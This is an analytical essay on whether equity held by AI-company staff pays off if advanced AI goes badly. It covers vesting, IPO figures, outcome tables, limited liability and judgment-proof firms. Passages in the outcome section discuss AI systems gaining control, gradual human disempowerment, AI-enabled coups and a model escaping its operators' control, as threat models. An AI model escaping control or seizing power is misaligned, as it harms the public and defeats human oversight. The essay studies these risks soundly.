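# Whether AI company shares pay off if advanced AI goes badly, and what that means for how staff judge a pause

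## What staff at AI companies own, and two arguments about a pause

Companies that build the most capable AI systems usually pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both grown so fast that fairly ordinary employees own stakes worth millions of dollars. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average stake at roughly $44 million.

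Many people inside these companies also think that their products could do enormous harm. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One proposed remedy is a pause, which means halting or deliberately slowing the training of more capable models until safety conditions are met. The views of staff matter because a company can hardly stop or continue against the will of the people who train its models. A pause would also affect their own finances. Whether it would help or hurt them is not obvious, because it depends on what their shares would pay if advanced AI went badly and what money would be worth if it went well.

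### Options, stock units and vesting

Staff equity is mostly stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price, which companies normally set at the share's appraised value on the day of the grant. The holder gains the difference between the market price and the exercise price, or nothing if the market price is lower. An RSU is a promise of a free share once the employee meets certain conditions, so it is worth the full share price.

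Either way, the employee has to wait. Granted shares become the employee's own on a vesting schedule, and someone who leaves early normally forfeits the part that has not vested. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received 14 million options at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024. A quarter of them vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. At the end of 2025 he could exercise about 5.8 million, and he had to stay to receive the other 8.2 million or so. Most of Anthropic's RSUs also require four years of service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explained that none of these could vest until the company's registration for the listing took effect.

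### Why the stake can dwarf the salary

Unlike a salary, which is a fixed dollar amount, a grant is a fixed number of shares, so its value multiplies if the company's does.

In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to keep calendars, handle conference logistics and process expenses. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) reports a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, with equity "a major component of the total compensation". The advertisement gave no number of shares, but the options Anthropic granted that year had an average exercise price of $1.30. If the new hire received 122,000 options, the underlying shares would have been worth about $159,000 at that price, roughly a year's pay. At $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares in the listing, the options would be worth 122,000 × ($83 − $1.30), or just under $10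 million. The same calculation for Rao gives more than $1.1 billion before tax, against a 2025 salary of $706,250.

How much staff gain depends more on when they received their shares than on their rank. An RSU granted at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's shares were worth $17.66, had grown almost fivefold in value by the listing, while the shares under a 2024 option had grown more than sixtyfold. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told Reuters that early junior hires should end up better off than senior people who joined just before the listing.

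The $44 million average overstates what staff already owned. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculates it by multiplying the roughly 2.8 billion shares covered by options and RSUs by $83, then dividing by 5,300 staff. This leaves out the cost of exercising the options, about $1 million per person. More importantly, staff had not yet earned much of the total. RSUs accounted for 1.03 billion of the shares, and on the day of the listing staff still had to complete the service required to receive them. Of the $119 billion in gains on options at the end of September, about $73 billion had vested. By these figures, around three-fifths of the total still depended on staff keeping their jobs.

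An average also hides how unevenly staff hold the shares, and only estimates of the distribution exist. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reported Hill's estimate that nearly 600 Anthropic employees hold more than $100 million each and about 2,800 hold more than $10 million. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, also estimates about 2,800 people, but these are current and former staff with at least $1 million of vested equity. Counting only vested equity must explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Both firms work from models and public information, and Reuters could not verify either figure.

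The best evidence of what OpenAI staff own comes from a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff of a private company sell shares at a set price. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early*. Around 75 sold the $30 million maximum, and some of those had shares left over.

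### Pausing alone, pausing together, and "pacing"

How a pause affects shareholders depends heavily on who else pauses. In a unilateral pause, one company halts or slows its training while its rivals continue. It still has to pay its staff and its data-centre bills as competitors train better models and take its customers. In a coordinated pause, all the leading developers halt or slow training under a common rule, so no competitor gets ahead, though the whole industry may grow more slowly.

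This difference is why so few people in the industry propose pausing first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the standard comparison in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Experts interviewed for Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) concluded that the companies need a neutral, government-backed body to check that they are all slowing down.

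The clearest public demand for a coordinated halt came in 2025, when a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

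The industry now prefers the looser word "pacing", which took hold in July 2026 with the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer would accept a pause this year that lowered the value of their shares.

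Other people use "pacing" to mean something much closer to a pause. In September 2026 a group of state lawmakers wrote a letter calling on the companies to agree on a joint pacing framework immediately, and to keep working together until safety research had overtaken the race for capability (New York State Assembly, 2026). On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*). Taken literally, that is a promise to slow down alone if need be. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had read the company's listing document three weeks earlier and concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, and would do the rest only if the whole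 industry did (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Amodei's promise and Mowshowitz's reading are hard to reconcile, and shareholders would care which is right.

A workable test for a pause is whether anybody trains more slowly than they otherwise would. A company that slows its training until it meets safety conditions is pausing, even if it calls this something else. Supporting work to build the tools isn't enough on its own.

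### The two arguments

Both arguments below concern only the shareholder's financial interest. An employee may also have reasons unrelated to her shares. She may favour a pause because she fears for her children, or oppose one because she expects a less careful rival to develop advanced AI first.

The catastrophe argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. After a catastrophe, shares in AI companies are worth nothing.
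3. A pause makes a catastrophe less likely.
4. A pause therefore makes it more likely that the shares pay.

Conclusion: someone with a large stake should welcome a pause, even if the stake is all they care about.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Its first premise is in Anthropic's own filing, as CBS News reported. David Hsu of the Wharton School told the broadcaster that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety, but he did not discuss what staff with shares should therefore want. The argument has two weaknesses. First, "catastrophe" covers very different events, and it is far from clear that shares would be worthless after all of them. Second, the premises do not establish that a pause would leave enough of the shares' value in the outcomes where they are worth something, and a better chance of a much smaller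 payment may be no improvement.

The capital argument starts from the opposite end.

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do, replaces human labour, and wages fall.
2. Income then goes to whoever owns capital, including shares in AI companies.
3. People can no longer work their way to wealth, so what they own when AGI arrives matters more than it would today.
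4. A pause may cut the value of the stake, which for many staff is most of the capital they have.

Conclusion: a pause threatens the holder with a bigger loss than the dollar figure suggests, and the holder has reason to resist it.

Others have written about the first three premises of this argument. The essayist who writes as L Rudolf L has argued that capital will matter more than ever after AGI, and a cruder version circulates among people who work in technology. Tech Brew linked the OpenAI share sale to a growing anxiety that anyone who does not secure their finances now will end up in a "permanent underclass" once AI takes the jobs. Amodei has a related worry, that AI will concentrate wealth to a degree "that will break society". But Fore reports that he wants those at the front of the boom to give away their wealth, and that he and his six co-founders have each pledged 80 per cent of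 their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. One can therefore accept that capital will matter more without concluding that one should keep it. The fourth premise also appears outside this argument. Some critics want AI companies to pay the staff who judge the risks of new models in cash, because staff who hold shares could lose a fortune by giving a warning.

The catastrophe argument is about how likely the shares are to pay off, and the capital argument is about how much the payoff matters to the person who gets it. Both could be sound, and a shareholder would then have to compare the sizes of the two effects.

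### An employee with $10 million of shares

Comparing sizes requires a specific example, so suppose an employee holds $10 million of shares in her company at today's price and has $2 million of other wealth, such as savings and a share in a house. The $10 million has vested and is net of any exercise price, but it is before tax, and none of it is cash yet. If Hill's estimate is roughly right, a little over half of Anthropic's staff hold more than $10 million in shares, so her holding would be close to the median there.

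Five-sixths of what she owns therefore depends on a single share price. Mint reported that Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17. A stake worth $10 million at the offer price was worth $13.4 million at the opening, a gain larger than all her other wealth, and $11.7 million at the close.

Whether she gains or loses from a pause comes down to these questions, each of which needs the answers before it.

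1. Do the shares pay? "AI goes badly" could mean human extinction, a disaster that bankrupts one company, or a world in which her employer grows immensely rich while most people lose their livelihoods. Her $10 million fares differently in each.
2. What does the money buy? Ten million dollars could be worth far more to her than it is now if wages collapse, or very little if AI makes most goods nearly free.
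3. When can she get it? Shares that she can sell next year do not depend on what happens in ten years, and staff at a newly listed company can usually sell only in stages.
4. What does a pause change? It may alter the chance of each outcome, the size of the payment and the date on which it arrives, and a unilateral pause will not alter them in the same way as a coordinated one.
5. Do prices and behaviour agree? If a pause would destroy the value of these companies, share prices should have dropped when their leaders began to call for a slowdown, and staff with the largest stakes should be the most reluctant to support one.

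## Sorting bad outcomes by whether shares still pay

Some bad AI outcomes would wipe out the employee's shares, and others would make her richer. After a coup or a gradual loss of human control, the shares could be extremely valuable or worthless.

An employee can sort bad outcomes by asking three questions. Does the company still earn money? Does anyone still enforce her legal claim to part of it? Does any of that money reach ordinary shares after other people take their part? If the answer to any of these is a flat no, her shares pay nothing.

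| Outcome | Does the company still earn? | Does anyone enforce the claim? | Does profit reach ordinary shares? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | No | No | Nothing |
| AI systems gain control, people survive | Possibly | Only while the AI systems or the remaining institutions allow it | Possibly, at first | Anything from a fortune to nothing |
| A small group or a state seizes power | Probably | Only for people the new rulers need or favour | Uncertain | Depends on who wins |
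| Nationalisation or a confiscatory tax | Yes | Yes, on new terms | In part | Smaller, but rarely nothing |
| A disaster ruins the company, the world goes on | No | Yes, but victims and creditors come first | No | Nothing |
| AI succeeds, wages collapse, few people own the capital | Yes, hugely | Yes | Yes, unless a cap or dilution intervenes | Very large |
| Commercial bust | Less than investors expected | Yes | In part | A fraction of today's price |

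### How profit reaches an ordinary share

Even when a company prospers and the courts work normally, the rights attached to a shareholder's shares can leave her with less than she would expect from the profits. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes Anthropic's share classes, which carry different rights. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company holds the Class T share and can elect most of the directors. Non-founder staff hold Class E shares, which vote on a few issues. If fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class E shares for nothing.

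That clause seems to take no money from staff, because Class E shares appear to carry only votes. The founders' Class F share ends the same way, but their wealth is in Class A shares. Financial Express lists between 241 and 246 million of these for each founder, worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price. Together the founders own roughly 9 per cent of the company and hold half the votes. They can't vote themselves a larger part of the profit, because all Class A shares have an equal claim on it.

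They can, however, decide that the company should earn less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for this reason. Shareholders also can't count on regular income. One section of Mowshowitz's commentary on the listing document is titled "There Will Be No Dividends", and without dividends a shareholder gets money only by selling to someone who expects the company to be worth more later.

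A profit cap takes money from shareholders only when the company does very well. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Suppose the example employee could receive at most three times today's price for her $10 million of shares. The cap would cost her nothing if the shares tripled, and $20 million if they would otherwise have risen fivefold.

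Dilution is more common. When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. This costs existing holders nothing if the new shares sell at a fair price, because the company receives cash worth as much as the part they give up. They lose when the company has to sell shares cheaply or give them away. If a company worth $1.5 trillion raises $300 billion, the old holders keep 83 per cent of it. If it has to raise the same sum after its value has fallen to $300 billion, they keep half, and so get only half of any later recovery.

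### Extinction, ruin and a commercial bust

If humans go extinct, the shares become worthless because no company, court or buyer is left. The employee would die too, so the loss of her $10 million would be a minor concern by comparison. Prices might soar for years before the catastrophe, though, and someone who sold during those years would have had the money to spend.

In another outcome, an AI disaster ruins one company while the rest of the world carries on. Suppose criminals use its model to shut down a country's hospitals and the courts hold the company liable. International Business Times reports that Anthropic conceded in its filing that damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure. Anthropic would have to pay uninsured damages from its own assets, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. Lenders and victims with court awards are paid before shareholders,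 so damages larger than the company's assets would reduce an employee's stake to nothing, although she would owe nothing beyond it. Her shares would be worthless because functioning courts had enforced other people's claims.

Whether the shares still pay depends largely on whose model did the damage. If it was a rival's, the employee's company might gain the rival's customers, or the same emergency rules might hurt it too. If it was her own company's, a fund with shares in every AI company would lose one holding among several, but the example employee, whose holdings are not spread out this way, would lose most of her wealth at once.

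A less dramatic bad outcome is a commercial bust, in which AI turns out to be useful but much less profitable than investors had hoped. Mowshowitz's figures for Anthropic illustrate how this could happen. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter, which he regarded as disappointing growth. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing capacity. That is about twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs to become far larger to pay for what it has ordered. It told investors not to expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates.

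If growth stalled, the company would have to renegotiate those contracts or sell new shares at a low price, which is when dilution hurts existing shareholders most. Courts would still enforce the employee's claim, but the company would be worth much less. Most other people might hardly notice, and some might be relieved, since an AI industry that disappoints its investors has probably not built systems that can replace everyone.

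### Huge profits for a few owners

A bust is bad for shareholders and tolerable for almost everyone else. Shareholders do well and almost everyone else does badly if AI does nearly all the work, wages collapse, and a few people own the companies that supply the AI.

A company could still earn money in such a world if it had customers with money, whether from wages, dividends or government payments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. If wages disappeared, much of that spending would too. But a company can also sell to other companies and to governments. Demand would shift towards whatever the remaining owners of wealth wanted, and an AI company would be well placed to supply it.

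Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* lays out the argument that shares in AI companies might then gain orders of magnitude relative to everything else. Afterwards, the ranking of rich and poor would barely change, because everyone would have equally good AI advice and their savings would grow at about the same rate.

One objection is that AI could make capital in general far more valuable while AI companies do only moderately well. If several developers sell nearly interchangeable systems, competition will push their prices down towards cost, and the profits may go to chip makers, mines and power stations instead. So the employee is betting both that owners will gain at the expense of workers and that her company will be among the winners.

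### What governments might take

The outcome that pays shareholders best also gives governments the strongest reason to take some of the money. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if AI automates all work and the rich don't become unusually generous, a steeply progressive global tax on capital or capital income is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

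Proposals for public stakes in AI companies range from 5% to full ownership. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, reported that OpenAI was considering giving the US government a 5% stake. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the same idea for all the leading developers. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, Senator Sanders's bill would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others to transfer half their stock to a public fund, with voting rights and equal representation on their boards. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for outright public ownership.

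If existing holders bore the cost equally and nothing else changed, a 5 per cent transfer would reduce the employee's $10 million to $9.5 million, and a 50 per cent transfer would reduce it to $5 million. The company's value would have to rise by a little over 5 per cent to make up for the first transfer and double to make up for the second.

Staff can infer little from Intel about how a compulsory transfer of half a company's stock would affect its value. Intel's shares have risen fivefold since the US government took 10 per cent of the company in August 2025, as the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan points out in *Automatic for the people?*, and some investors may think that a company with the state as a shareholder is too big to fail. But Intel is one company in a boom for chip makers, and Washington invested about $10 billion in it, whereas Sanders's bill would take shares without paying for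 them.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers outright seizure the least likely route to nationalisation, at least in most democracies. He thinks nationalisation starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun. These measures could reduce the value of shares without anybody taking them, for example if a veto kept a company from selling its best model. If the US government did seize shares, the constitution would require it to pay just compensation. Compensation at the market price would give the employee roughly what her shares were worth on the day of the seizure, so she would miss only the later gains. The government pays no such compensation for a tax, and Chivers notes that Amodei has himself proposed taxing AI companies to pay for a universal basic income.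 Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* surveys several options, including "universal basic capital", in which the government gives everyone assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund.

Of these, only confiscation without compensation reduces the stake to zero. If the employee's $10 million in shares rose fivefold and the state then took 80 per cent of them, she would still have $10 million, twice what she would have after a bust that halved the price.

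### Whether property rights survive a change of rulers

In all of these cases, a state still exists and applies its own laws. A share is an entry in a register, and it has value because courts and police would act against anyone who ignored it. If somebody else takes power, they may have no reason to enforce an employee's shares.

People who debate this often bring up the French nobility, which lost property in the Revolution but survived as a propertied class. In November 1789 the National Assembly nationalised Church land, mainly to solve the state's financial crisis, and later assemblies confiscated the estates of people they regarded as enemies, many of them nobles who had fled abroad. In the Eure, part of Normandy, nobles owned about a quarter of the land before the Revolution, and some of them enlarged their estates by buying former Church land. Families limited the losses of those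 who had fled, and in 1825 the restored monarchy granted compensation with a nominal value of about a billion francs.

National figures also suggest continuity. *The magnitude of the changes initiated by the French Revolution* (2018) quotes the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the richest tenth of French people owned 80 to 90 per cent of the country's wealth throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Inequality probably fell between 1780 and 1810, then slowly rose again.

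This is less reassuring than it looks. Piketty's figures describe the size of the top tenth's share, but the people in that tenth changed as townspeople who bought confiscated land rose and some nobles sank. An employee wants to know whether she will keep her own shares, and a society can stay just as unequal after taking them from her. The compensation also arrived more than thirty years after the confiscations began. The revolutionaries also chose whose land to take. They took the Church's because it owned a lot and the state needed money, and they took that of nobles who fled because they considered them enemies. Shares in a dominant AI company are more like the Church's land than a farm in Normandy, because they are extremely valuable, easy to find in one register and useful to anybody who wants to govern.

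Owners can also lose their position without any confiscation, as Europe's landed aristocracy did when it fell behind the owners of mines and factories during the Industrial Revolution. The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses this history to question whether owners who contribute almost nothing could live indefinitely off the surplus from a competitive economy of AI systems, even if humans owned everything at the start and the transition was peaceful. A reader replying on the forum LessWrong objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with a single interest. This is a good objection for an individual shareholder. A landowner who moved his money into railways could do well while the aristocracy declined, and someone with shares in an AI company already owns part of the new industry.

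Kulveit and colleagues see a deeper problem with historical comparisons. Governments have seized property and revoked rights many times, but even the worst of them depended on people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. This dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits, with automated police and administration, would have much less reason to listen to its people. Kulveit and colleagues liken it to countries that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. Such a state would need the AI company, but would have much less need for its shareholders, and still less for former staff whose jobs AI now does.

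The same reasoning applies to a small group that seizes power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that coups have always required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace them. They also warn that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and those people could well be the leaders of an AI company. The employee might then own shares in the organisation that had taken over the country. Even so, leaders who held a tenth of the shares and controlled the courts could increase their stake tenfold by cancelling everybody else's. They might honour the shares from habit or loyalty, or because they still needed investors, but she could not force them to. If a hostile government seized power instead, her connection to the company might even count against her.

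If AI systems themselves gain control, whether shares still pay depends partly on how quickly it happens. After a sudden takeover, the company's data centres might keep running, but no court could make them earn money for shareholders. A gradual loss of control could be very profitable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms while AI systems make more and more economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative case, output booms, and owning capital is one way people could still benefit. A shareholder might grow richer and notice nothing wrong. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so even if shares still paid, the income might not cover the rising price of necessities.

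*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes scenarios in which advanced AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions until a general collapse becomes more likely. In such a collapse, shares might lose their value along with most other assets, even if nobody had taken over. A shareholder could also lose out without a collapse, if forged records became so common that she could no longer prove what she owned.

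Historically, property has often survived when one group of people replaced another in power, particularly if the new rulers needed the owners or the owners were not their main target. There is no precedent for rulers who need neither workers nor taxpayers, so shareholders have no good basis for assuming that such rulers would either respect their claims or cancel them.

### Illustrative numbers for the example employee

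The employee needs numbers to compare these outcomes with the effect of a pause. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not forecasts. Each outcome has a probability and a multiple, which is the future value of the shares divided by their value today. "Shared growth" means that AI makes the economy much larger and most people benefit. "Concentrated gains" is the future with collapsed wages and few owners, and "ordinary AI" is the commercial bust.

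| Outcome | Probability | Multiple | Payoff on $10 million | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 35% | 3 | $30 million | $10.5 million |
| Concentrated gains | 20% | 5 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Ordinary AI | 25% | 0.5 | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Company ruined | 10% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **$21.75 million** |

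The expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is $21.75 million. That is 2.175 times what the shares are worth today, or growth of about 8 per cent a year over ten years, an unremarkable return on a risky investment. But she has a 45 per cent chance of ending up with less than she has now, including a 20 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. In the outcomes where the shares are worth something, her average payoff is about $27.2 million.

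Shared growth and concentrated gains account for 94 per cent of the expected payoff, so the result is sensitive to how much the shares rise in those two outcomes. If the shares rose tenfold under concentrated gains instead of fivefold, the expected payoff would be $31.75 million.

The table leaves out a government taking the shares, a coup and AI systems in control because the payoffs in those cases are so uncertain. An employee who worries about them can lower the concentrated-gains figure, since other people would gain most from taking her shares in that future. If she thinks a quarter of that 20 per cent would end in a seizure that left her with nothing, the expected payoff falls by $2.5 million, to $19.25 million. If she instead expects a compulsory transfer of half the stock whenever gains are concentrated, it falls to $16.75 million.

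## Limited liability and the losses that shares leave out

In the example employee's figures, her shares pay $0 whether her company is ruined or humanity goes extinct, though extinction is vastly worse. The reason is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, whatever harm the company does. Large companies could hardly exist without it, because few people would buy shares if they could lose their homes in a lawsuit against the company. But the rule also means that once a disaster has made their shares worthless, shareholders have no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

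### How damages reach a shareholder

Because lenders and victims collect before shareholders do, the payoff can be written as a formula:

payoff to all shareholders = max(0, V − D − L)

V is the value of everything the company has, including its expected profits. D is what it owes to lenders and suppliers, and L is what courts order it to pay in damages. "Max" means the larger of the two numbers in brackets, so the payoff never falls below zero.

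The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, counting only shares that already exist. The $1.5 trillion figure adds shares that staff and others have yet to receive. Suppose V − D is $1.1 trillion and the employee's $10 million is her part of it.

| Damages | Left for shareholders | Her stake |
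|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 trillion | $10 million |
| $110 billion | $990 billion | $9 million |
| $550 billion | $550 billion | $5 million |
| $1.1 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $11 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everyone dies, so nobody sues | Nothing | Nothing |

Shareholders bear the first $1.1 trillion of damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them good reason to be careful. Victims bear any damages above that amount.

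The same thing happens in the employee's own forecast. Suppose she could cut the chance of her company's ruin by one percentage point and spread that point proportionally over the outcomes in which her shares pay. Her expected payoff would rise by about $272,000, as it would if she cut the chance of extinction by one point instead.

Anthropic's shares would probably reach zero long before damages reached $1.1 trillion, because a disaster would also reduce V by driving customers away. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments for computing and other purchases at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. International Business Times reports that some of the cloud contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash, and its listing and a private share sale raised up to $107.3 billion more. If revenue collapsed,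 commitments that now look like growth plans would become debts nearly four times as large as those two sums combined.

### A riskier project that pays shareholders more

Suppose the employee's company has to choose between two ways of building its next model. The careful project is certain to leave the company worth $1 trillion. The hasty project skips some safety tests to reach customers sooner. It has a 90% chance of leaving the company worth $1.3 trillion and a 10% chance of producing a model that causes a disaster. The disaster would do $5 trillion of damage, but the company would have only $800 billion to pay for it.

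| Average result, in billions of dollars | Careful project | Hasty project |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders receive | 1,000 | 0.9 × 1,300 = 1,170 |
| Victims lose without compensation | 0 | 0.1 × (5,000 − 800) = 420 |
| Shareholders and victims together | 1,000 | 750 |

On average, the hasty project leaves shareholders $170 billion better off, but leaves shareholders and victims together $250 billion worse off. If the employee's $10 million stake is 1/100,000 of the company, choosing haste raises her average payoff to $11.7 million. Her average payoff would be the same if the disaster did $50 trillion of damage or killed everybody. For society, the hasty project is the worse choice if the disaster does more than $2.5 trillion of damage.

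The example leaves out everyone who gains from AI without owning shares. If faster progress also brought patients and customers an average of $250 billion in benefits they didn't pay for, the two projects would be equally good for society. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, gives such benefits as a reason to keep developers' insurance affordable, which a cap on their liability would help to do. Trout adds that a cap changes less than it seems to, because a company's solvency already limits what it can pay.

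### Lenders can protect themselves and strangers cannot

Economists first studied this problem as a conflict between a company's owners and its lenders. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling imagined an owner-manager who borrows money and then chooses between two investments of equal value, one much riskier than the other. If he takes the riskier one and it succeeds, he keeps the gain. If it fails, the lenders bear much of the loss. Choosing the riskier investment for this reason is called risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that lenders expect it and charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, so the owner bears the cost.

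Robert Merton's *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974) treats a share as a kind of option. When a company's debts fall due, shareholders will pay them and keep the company if it is worth more than it owes. Otherwise they will walk away and leave it to the lenders. Like any option, a share becomes more valuable when the range of possible outcomes widens, because the good outcomes get better while the share's value still can't fall below zero.

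The effect is strong only when a company is close to insolvency. Anthropic is valued at $1.1 trillion, so its shareholders gain little from ordinary uncertainty about next year's sales. Limited liability matters to them only if some possible losses exceed the company's value, as they would in a disaster costing several trillion dollars.

Unlike lenders, the victims of such a disaster could not have charged more interest in advance for the risk. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell calls someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay all the damages they owe. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 one. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, because it has only $100 million to lose.

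In Shavell's model, a company that doesn't mind risk for its own sake goes ahead with a dangerous activity whenever

b > x + p × y

where b is the benefit to the company, x is what it spends on care, p is the probability of an accident and y is its assets. For society, the right test replaces y with the full harm. Before anyone pays damages, the hasty project raises the company's average value by $250 billion, to $1.25 trillion. If x is zero, the owners compare that gain with a tenth of $800 billion, which is $80 billion, and go ahead. Had they compared it with a tenth of $5 trillion, which is $500 billion, they would have refused.

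Shavell also found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability for companies that could not pay in full for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, and one with few assets takes too little care. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have, so proper care frees it from the whole bill. But this rule doesn't stop companies from starting projects that are too dangerous even when done carefully, since a careful company pays nothing for the harm it causes. It also requires a court to decide what proper care would have been, which is hard for a technology whose makers still disagree about how to control it.

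### Extinction leaves nobody to sue

Some remedies for a $5 trillion disaster would not work for extinction. Lawmakers could require AI companies to hold more assets, or make shareholders pay the company's damages out of their own money. Under unlimited liability, the example employee could lose her other $2 million as well as her shares if her company were ruined. In an extinction she would lose all $12 million under limited or unlimited liability, so limited liability is only part of the problem. Nobody can pay more than they have, and after an extinction there would be no court to order payment and no victim to receive it.

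Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. Any financial deterrent has to work before a catastrophe, while the company is solvent and its shareholders are alive.

Trout discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents correlated with uninsurable ones. If a model escaped its operators' control and did $10 million of damage, the company might have to pay much more than that because the same failure could have been catastrophic. Trout doubts that this would work, because such awards might violate the US constitution's guarantee of due process and accidents that give useful warning may be hard to find. Courts would also have to guess how strong the correlation was, and companies might decide that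 good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on expert estimates of the risk. In the two-project example, any fee above $170 billion on the hasty project would make shareholders prefer the careful one. Setting the fee for a small chance of extinction would be difficult because extinction has no market price. The government would have to choose a number, and the companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a low one.

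Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the groups won damages, shareholders would pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened.

### The damages Anthropic says it may be unable to insure

Insurance could also make a company pay for the risk of harm before the harm occurs. The company pays its premium every year while it is solvent, and an insurer that can see dangerous behaviour will charge more for it.

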